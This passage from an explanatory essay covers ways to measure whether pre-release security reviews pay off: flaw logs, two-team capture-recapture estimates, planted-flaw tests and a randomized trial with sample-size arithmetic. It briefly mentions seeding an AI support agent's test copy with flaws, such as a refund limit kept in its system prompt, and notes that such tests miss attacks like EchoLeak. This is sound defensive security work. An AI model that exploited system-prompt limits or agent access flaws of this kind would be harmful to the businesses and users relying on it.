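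If an outsider can find a flaw in minutes and the company can fix it in hours, a review that included the same simple check would very likely have been worth doing, regardless of how many other products have the flaw.

### Data that would measure the effect

A company could start by recording each flaw its reviews find before release, along with its severity, the step that found it, and whether the developer fixed it. When a flaw turns up after release, the company would add whether the review had covered that part of the product and whether the flaw existed at the time. Paradox could then say whether its penetration testers had missed the access-check flaw or had never been asked to test that part of the system. The company could also see which steps find nothing and drop them.

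The company still wouldn't know how many flaws both the reviewers and the outsiders had missed. It could estimate this by having two teams review the same product separately. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so the true number is probably higher.

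A company can also plant known flaws in a test copy and count how many its reviewers find. For the support agent, someone could move the refund limit into the system prompt, leave an old account active with a weak password, and remove the access check from the order lookup. This test won't show much about whether reviewers would catch attacks like EchoLeak, because whoever plants a flaw has to know about it first.

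The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned products to a full or a short review. After release, the same outside testers would need to spend equal time on each product, so that famous products didn't get extra attention, without knowing which review it had received. The trial would be limited to less risky products, because those that could do serious harm would need a full review anyway.

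If 10% of products had a serious flaw after a short review and 5% after a full one, the trial would need about 430 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The software firm releases 12 products or major updates a month, so it would need about six years even if every release could be included. A large cloud provider or a group of companies that pooled their releases could do it much faster.
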